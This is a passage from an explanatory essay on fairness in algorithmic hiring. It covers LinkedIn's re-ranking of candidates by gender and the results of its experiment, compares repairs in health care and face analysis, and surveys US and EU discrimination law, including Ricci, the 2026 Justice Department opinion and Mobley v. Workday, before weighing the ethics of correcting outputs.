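Outside researchers can no longer repeat the original test exactly. According to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, European data protection law now covers many of the photographs, so the organisation no longer distributes them. It has instead released the services' original outputs, which researchers can use to check the 2018 paper but not to test a newer model.

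### How LinkedIn re-ranks candidates

Recruiters use LinkedIn's Talent Search to find people to contact about a job. The system retrieves everyone who meets the recruiter's criteria, then a model ranks them by the likelihood of a successful hire. LinkedIn compared each gender's share of the candidates near the top of the list with its share of everyone who met the criteria. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes how the company corrected the differences.

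Suppose a group's share of the people who meet the criteria is p. In the first k places of the list, for every k, the rule aims for

⌊p × k⌋ ≤ number of people from the group ≤ ⌈p × k⌉

where the brackets on the left mean rounding down and those on the right mean rounding up. The software fills the list from the top. If a group is about to fall below its minimum, the next place goes to that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate. Otherwise it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that hasn't reached its maximum.

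Suppose 40% of the people who meet the criteria are women, and the top four women have 87, 81, 79 and 77 points. In the table, M95 means a man with 95 points.

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order by score | M95 | M94 | M92 | M91 | M90 | M89 | M88 | W87 | M86 | M85 |
| Fewest women allowed so far | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
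| Order after re-ranking | M95 | M94 | W87 | M92 | W81 | M91 | M90 | W79 | M89 | W77 |

The woman with 87 points moves from eighth place to third. Three more women enter the top ten, and three men, with 88, 86 and 85 points, drop out. The order among the women and among the men stays the same, as it does when an employer sets a separate threshold for each group.

This simple rule always meets the minimums when there are up to three groups. With four or more, several groups can need the same place in the list to meet their minimums, and only one of them can fill it. Geyik and colleagues designed another version that can revise its earlier choices, and proved that it always meets the minimums. In simulations, however, it departed significantly more from the model's ranking than the simple rule did. Testing several versions on real users would have been impractical, so LinkedIn chose the simple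 rule because it was easy to implement, had done well in the simulations and only had to handle a small number of gender categories.

### The online experiment

In 2018 LinkedIn tested the rule for three weeks on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw re-ranked results, and the rest saw the model's original ranking.

| Measure | Model's order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Searches in which no gender fell below its minimum at any place | 33% | 95% |
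| Average skew of the less represented gender in the first 100 places | −0.259 | −0.011 |
| Messages sent to candidates | baseline | within 1%, no significant change |
| Messages that candidates answered positively | baseline | within 1%, no significant change |

Skew is the logarithm of a group's share of the list divided by its share of the pool, so it is zero when the two shares are equal. The paper defines skew with natural logarithms, so −0.259 means that the less represented gender's share of the list was typically 77% of its share of the pool. But the paper's worked example uses base-10 logarithms, which would make the figure 55%. With either base, the re-ranked lists came within 3% of the target.

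The increase from 33% to 95% shows mainly that the software worked as LinkedIn had designed it to. The more informative result is that recruiters sent as many messages and got as many positive answers as before, which suggests that the lower-scoring candidates who moved up were about as useful to them. LinkedIn then introduced the rule for all recruiters. These results don't show whether more women received messages or jobs.

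*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) also found little conflict between representation and results when it examined the candidates recruiters contacted in human and algorithm-assisted hiring. Men were over-represented in 74 of 87 job categories, but contacting a fairer mix of men and women didn't reduce the rate of positive responses. The choice of recruiter accounted for only 2.7% of the variation in fairness.

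The rule matches the proportions of the candidate pool, so it reproduces any bias in them. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that men list more skills at a lower level of proficiency than women do. A search for a particular skill may therefore find too many men, and re-ranking would preserve their share. The rounding also gives little protection to small groups. If a group makes up 5% of the pool, the rule does not require any of its members to appear in the first 19 places, and many recruiters may not look much further.

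Outsiders began to check LinkedIn's account only years later. *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search* (2025) collected search results for a range of occupations, estimated each person's gender and race, and found that some groups were under-represented in the rankings. This doesn't necessarily mean that the 2018 repair had stopped working, because the audit also covered race, which the original rule did not, and errors in the estimates can distort the measured gaps.

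### Matching the repair to the fault

In health care and face analysis, audits of finished models led to prevention, through a new target or a new model. LinkedIn also considered prevention but preferred to correct the outputs, because its models and their inputs changed often. Other software also edited the list before recruiters saw it, for example to remove people who worked at the recruiter's own company. A correction at the end still works after such changes. Geyik and colleagues describe it as a "fail-safe" that can operate alongside better data or training.

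LinkedIn's repair would have done harm in the hospital, because making the selection rates equal would have cut the share of Black patients in the programme from 17.7% to about 12%. The hospital could have used its medical records to set a lower threshold for Black patients, but it would still have ranked the patients of each race by expected cost, which disadvantages anyone who gets less care than they need, including poor white patients. Predicting illness rather than cost addresses the problem for all of these patients.

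A fault in the data needs a different repair. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models* reports a study of women insured through Medicaid, the US programme for people on low incomes, in which reweighing the training data reduced racial bias in predictions of postpartum depression more than leaving out race did. Reweighing would not have revealed that the hospital was predicting the wrong thing.

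The face classifiers had a suitable target but predicted it badly for one group. Customers couldn't set a separate threshold for each gender, since gender was what they were trying to find out, and Microsoft and Megvii supplied labels without scores they could adjust. Only the vendors could improve the predictions.

The evidence also differs in strength. LinkedIn assigned recruiters at random, so the re-ranking must have caused the change in representation, though the company was testing its own product. In the hospital data, the researchers changed only the target, so the target caused the difference between their models, but those models never chose real patients. The face analysis companies changed products in use, and independent researchers measured the result. But without a control group, nobody can say how much of the improvement would have happened without the audit.

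## What discrimination law permits before and after training

LinkedIn moves some candidates up its lists because of their gender, while the hospital researchers changed what a model predicted and did not use race in their new models. Both changes narrowed a gap, but discrimination law treats them very differently. In the United States, much depends on when and why a developer uses the protected attribute, and courts have ruled directly on almost none of the technical methods.

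### Two rules that pull in different directions

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law on discrimination at work, forbids employers to treat people differently because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. This applies even when an employer relies on accurate statistics about a group. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a Los Angeles employer that made women pay more into its pension fund because women live longer on average. The average was correct, but many women die young, and Title VII protects each woman as an individual.

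Title VII also covers disparate impact. The Supreme Court read this into the law in 1971, in a case about a power company that required a high school diploma and an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black applicants disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. Congress accepted the theory in 1991. A lawsuit now has three steps, according to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the lawyers who advise the US government:

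1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

The model that hired 90% of men and 20% of women because of career breaks would probably fail the first step. If the employer corrects this by lowering the threshold for women, it risks a disparate treatment claim from men.

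### Changing scores and discarding results

There is also a specific ban on that repair. In 1991 Congress made it unlawful to adjust scores, "use different cutoff scores" or otherwise alter the results of employment-related tests because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was targeting public employment offices that had reported applicants' test scores as percentiles within their own racial group, but the wording also fits an employer that hires men who score above 0.6 and women who score above 0.4. A vendor could argue that a score computed from a CV isn't a "test", but the general rule against disparate treatment would still apply.

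Federal law is much less of an obstacle to setting a lower threshold for older workers or disabled people. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that the federal age discrimination law lets employers favour older workers over younger ones, and people without disabilities cannot claim under federal disability law that an employer discriminated against them by favouring disabled people. Some states, however, also protect younger workers.

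In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven threw out the results of an exam for firefighters who wanted to become lieutenants because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. On that exam, 25 of 43 white candidates, 6 of 19 Black candidates and 3 of 15 Hispanic candidates had passed, and all ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that throwing out the results was disparate treatment of those who had passed. To justify its decision, the city needed strong evidence that using the results would make it liable. The impact ratio of 0.54 for Black candidates wasn't enough without evidence that the exam was unrelated to the job or that an equally valid alternative existed.

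The Court added that Title VII doesn't prohibit an employer from considering how to design a test that offers everyone a fair opportunity, as long as it does so before giving the test. Most of the legal case for preventive methods rests on this passage.

An employer also can't excuse a biased screen by making up for it later. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54% of Black candidates and 80% of white candidates passed a written test for promotion. The state then promoted enough of the Black candidates who had passed that 23% of all Black candidates got the job, compared with 14% of white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these promotions didn't excuse the test, because the Black candidates who had failed it never got a chance at promotion.

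The Court was more tolerant of voluntary plans that treat sex as one consideration among several. In 1987 it upheld a California agency's decision to promote a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, in a type of job that no woman at the agency had ever held. An automatic two-point bonus for women would have been harder to defend, even before the 1991 ban.

### Using the attribute only in the design

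In 2017 the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues took *Ricci* as a reason to build fairness into algorithms in advance, since correcting their results afterwards could resemble what New Haven did. The law professor Pauline Kim replied that the case allows auditing too. An employer that finds a disparity can change the tool for future applicants, as long as it doesn't take results away from people who have already competed. On her reading, the restriction applies once particular applicants have been judged, and a model that has finished training may not have judged anyone yet.

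If developers use race or sex to design a model but not to score applicants, any two applicants with the same other features get the same score, regardless of race or sex. Developers need those attributes to find out which features act as proxies for them, and the third step of a disparate impact case relies on a comparison of how alternative practices affect each group.

Opponents draw on *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, the 2023 decision that struck down the race-conscious admissions programs at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that admissions are zero-sum, so a benefit for some applicants comes at the expense of others. The same is true of jobs. The ruling concerned universities, and the constitutional guarantee of equal protection doesn't bind private employers, but Title VII's wording closely resembles that of the funding law the Court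 applied to Harvard.

The Office of Legal Counsel goes further, arguing that even a race-neutral act is intentional discrimination against the group it disadvantages if the motive is to alter racial balance. Taken literally, this would make most preventive methods intentional discrimination when developers use them to equalise racial selection rates, even if the finished model has no access to race.

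That position is contested. One authority cited for it is Justice Alito's 2024 dissent in a case about a selective high school in Virginia. The school had replaced its entrance exam with a race-neutral process that was expected to change its racial make-up. An appeals court upheld the new process, and Alito dissented from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear the case. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority in the Harvard case, wrote there that governments may still act against the effects of past discrimination in ways that don't classify people by race. But reweighing classifies people by race, since the developer has to look up each past applicant's group to calculate the weights. The Supreme Court hasn't decided whether this legally counts as racial classification when the people classified aren't the ones competing for the job.

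### Four methods under these rules

| Method | How the employer uses race or sex | Likely position in US employment law |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the less discriminatory of two equally accurate models | Compares selection rates on test data | Safest of the four |
| Reweighing | Weights past cases by group and outcome | Defensible, especially with evidence of biased labels |
| Constrained training | Limits the gap between groups while training | Uncertain |
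| Group thresholds | Looks up each applicant's group when deciding | Very probably unlawful |

Suppose two models are each right about 80% of people, one with an impact ratio of 0.7 and the other with 0.9. An employer that insists on the first can lose at the third step, so it would be strange if adopting the second were also unlawful. The Office of Legal Counsel accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative can be evidence of discriminatory intent. But it doesn't reconcile this with its view of race-neutral acts meant to change racial balance, and choosing a model for its impact ratio looks like one. The employer should choose before it scores the applicants, because swapping models after seeing the results would invite comparison with New Haven.

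An employer's defence of reweighing depends on its reason for the weights. If independent assessors had reviewed the old applications and found that managers rejected qualified women, the employer could say that the weights correct a measurement error. If it knew only that the hiring rates differed, its purpose would look more like balance for its own sake. Because the weights are the same in both cases, its defence would depend on what it had written down about their purpose. Relabelling is harder to defend than reweighing, as the earlier discussion of falsified data suggested.

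Constrained training usually sacrifices some measured accuracy, and then the employer can't say that it picked an equally effective alternative. Training to a target, such as an impact ratio of 0.8, also looks more like using a quota than choosing between two finished models does. The Office of Legal Counsel maintains that white and male applicants can bring disparate impact claims too, and that an employer can't defeat such a claim by citing racial diversity as a business goal. So an employer whose model selects fewer white applicants because of its constraint could face a claim under both rules.

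The finished formula can also create legal risk. The university that added 10 points for everyone in human-computer interaction did so because most of its women worked there. Courts have long looked behind neutral wording like this. In 1915 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma rule that exempted men from a literacy test if their ancestors could vote in 1866, which in practice meant white men. The hidden preferences that Lipton and colleagues object to are therefore also a legal risk when a developer adopts a proxy on purpose.

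Setting a different threshold for each group requires knowing every applicant's protected attribute, and it falls within the wording of the 1991 ban. But an employer can still correct outputs by changing the threshold for everyone, and a more lenient one often raises the impact ratio. The employer then spends more on interviews but treats nobody differently because of their sex or race.

### The federal retreat, and the states

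Most lawsuits over hiring software rely on the theory of disparate impact, which the federal government has been trying to end. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set the goal of eliminating the theory "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). In December 2025, the Justice Department removed the theory from its rules for recipients of federal funds, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*.

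The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on 9 June 2026. It declares the EEOC's reading of disparate impact claims under Title VII unconstitutional, though it doesn't declare the claims themselves wholly invalid. Under the narrower reading it adopts, a disparity matters only as a sign of likely intentional discrimination, and an employer would have to show only that its practice is a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose. A tool that picks people who resemble current staff would probably meet that standard, even without evidence that it predicts performance.

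The alternative in the third step would have to work just as well at no greater cost, and if either point were reasonably debatable, the employer would win. That standard is hard to meet when comparing models. With 10,000 test cases, an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 0.8 percentage points, so lawyers could dispute almost any small difference.

In the opinion, the lawyers also argue that the EEOC's 1978 guidelines demand too much proof that a test works, since an employer has to document 34 "essential" items to show that it predicts job performance. They add that employers often can't know whether a practice has a disparate impact until they measure it, which brings race into the evaluation of almost everything they do. An employer could take this as a warning against auditing. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reported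 that the opinion complicates decisions about whether to continue such tests.

The opinion doesn't bind the courts. Crowell & Moring advised clients that employers can still face disparate impact liability under Title VII. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce the statute, according to the National Law Review. But who will sue has changed, because the EEOC adopted an enforcement plan in June 2026 that puts disparate treatment first, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*.

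The EEOC also withdrew its 1979 guidelines on affirmative action, effective 6 July 2026. According to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026), the Supreme Court decisions that allowed some voluntary plans, including the 1987 decision, remain in force. But Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026) warns that employers can no longer defend a preference by saying that they relied on the guidelines in good faith.

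*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026) defends the older reading. Burrows, a former chair of the EEOC, argues that disparate impact law applies the right test to any screening device, which is whether it measures what the job requires. That test matters more when even the employer can't explain a tool's rejections.

Some states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, make an employer's testing for bias, or its failure to test, relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026 Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using postcodes as a proxy for protected groups. Connecticut followed in October 2026 with a law that stops employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination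 claims, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). A national employer therefore has good reason to keep measuring disparities, whatever federal officials think of it.

### What *Mobley v. Workday* has decided

The most closely watched test of these rules is Derek Mobley's lawsuit against the software vendor Workday. He sued in February 2023, alleging discrimination based on race, age and disability. Mobley says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software, and that none of them hired him. According to HR Dive, the rejections often came immediately or in the middle of the night, which led him to infer that software had made the decisions.

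The tools differ in how they could discriminate. Judge Rita Lin's order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* describes one that compares the skills in an application with those in the job advert and rates the match from "strong" to "low". The plaintiffs allege that another learns which candidates an employer disfavours and recommends fewer people like them, which would be label bias.

Workday first argued that it doesn't employ the applicants. In July 2024 Lin ruled that they could sue it as an agent of the employers, which had allegedly handed it part of their hiring decisions. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to bring their age claims together. According to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), she considered the alleged use of Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen applicants a single policy, even though its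 effects might vary between employers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* adds that Workday could contest the grouping once both sides had exchanged evidence.

In March 2026 Lin held that the age discrimination law covers job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. In July she refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* page. On 22 June she also let claims under California law proceed, even for applicants who live elsewhere, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in California. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that under that law a vendor can be directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable.

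The same order let a proxy claim go ahead. One plaintiff, who has asthma and survived cancer, alleges that the tools can infer poor health from medical leave and from patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Workday told HR Dive that its tools consider only job qualifications, not protected traits, but ignoring those traits wouldn't answer a claim about proxies.

All these rulings are about whether the claims may proceed. Lin hasn't decided whether Workday's tools discriminated, whether they scored any particular plaintiff, or whether Workday acted as the employers' agent. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to represent larger classes of applicants (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026). On 10 November Workday opposed the request and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined.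 She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's arguments. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features ever scored most of the 15,000. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age, because the data contain no ages, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday's comparison between employers is less persuasive. Plaintiffs reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from almost 500 that hadn't. Most applications end that way with or without AI, so this is weak evidence on whether the features made older applicants' chances worse. A better test would compare older and younger applicants' success with the features on and off, which would require obtaining or estimating their ages.

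The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion expressly excludes the age discrimination law and doesn't interpret California law, so its reasoning is relevant mainly to the race and sex claims under Title VII. Because the case is about disparate impact, it may end without a ruling on whether a vendor may reweigh its data or constrain its training.

### European duties and limits

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems, which include tools for hiring and credit scoring, to examine their training, validation and test data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination. They must also take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on. The Act doesn't set a maximum gap between groups or specify a method.

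To look for racial bias, a developer usually needs to know people's race, but EU data protection law generally forbids processing data on race, health, religion or sexual orientation. The AI Act makes an exception for developers of high-risk systems when such data are strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access, share the data with nobody else, and delete them once the bias is corrected. The ban doesn't cover sex and age, so developers can use them under the ordinary data protection rules.

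These conditions suit reweighing or constrained training, in which the developer uses the attribute for a limited time, but hardly suit racial thresholds, which require each new applicant's race for as long as the system runs. They also don't allow an outside auditor or the employer that bought the tool to access the attribute.

As passed, the Act applied these duties to hiring and credit tools from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest and opening the exception to developers and users of other AI systems. The EU's discrimination laws apply to hiring tools regardless of the AI Act's timetable. Under these laws, an employer whose practice disadvantages a protected group must show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim, which is a stricter test than the one the Office of Legal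 Counsel proposes.

EU law also permits positive action to make up for disadvantages, within limits that the Court of Justice has set mostly in cases about women in public employment. In 1995 it rejected a rule that automatically preferred a woman to an equally qualified man wherever women were underrepresented. Two years later it accepted a similar rule that allowed a man to be chosen if his individual circumstances outweighed the preference for women. In 2000 it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred adequately qualified women to better qualified men, but accepted a German one that guaranteed qualified women interviews. A lower threshold for hiring women would therefore be hard to defend, but using software to bring more qualified women to interview would be easier to defend.

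### The moral argument over compensation

People disagree about whether output correction is right, regardless of what the law allows. Its defenders value its openness. If an employer hires men who score above 0.6 and women who score above 0.4, everyone can see which group benefits and by how much, and critics can challenge the thresholds. The employer can also introduce the thresholds immediately and remove them later. Better labels may take years to collect, which is too late for women who need jobs now.

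Critics object that the cause of the discrimination remains, as it would have if the hospital had only lowered its threshold for Black patients. Separate thresholds also help or harm individuals because of their group. A man who never wronged anyone may lose his place to a woman who was never wronged. A lower threshold can also favour the members of a group whom the managers had treated better than others, such as women without career breaks.

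One reply is that every statistical model scores people based on what happened to others who resemble them. An applicant with a career break gets a low score because of how employers treated other people with breaks. But a career break can at least be relevant to a job, and sex and race have a history as grounds for exclusion that career breaks lack.

Some applicants also lose out under prevention. If the employer has 50 jobs and the number of women it hires rises from 10 to 20, the number of men falls from 40 to 30, whichever method it uses. With thresholds, the men who lose out are those with the lowest scores among the 40, and the employer could name them. Reweighing changes the model, and nobody knows whose results changed unless the employer also trains a model without the weights. Some of those who lose out may be women, like those in machine learning under the university's bonus for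 human-computer interaction.

A burden isn't unfair just because it is hard to see. If managers hired ten unqualified men and turned down ten qualified women, the men got their jobs by mistake, and correcting the mistake wrongs nobody. If the records are right and the gap comes from unequal schooling, the ten men would probably have done the work better, and hiring ten women instead is a redistribution. There may be good reasons for it, but the employer owes those men the same justification whether it used weights or thresholds. An employer that prefers prevention could also train an unweighted model and publish how many decisions differ between the two models for each group.
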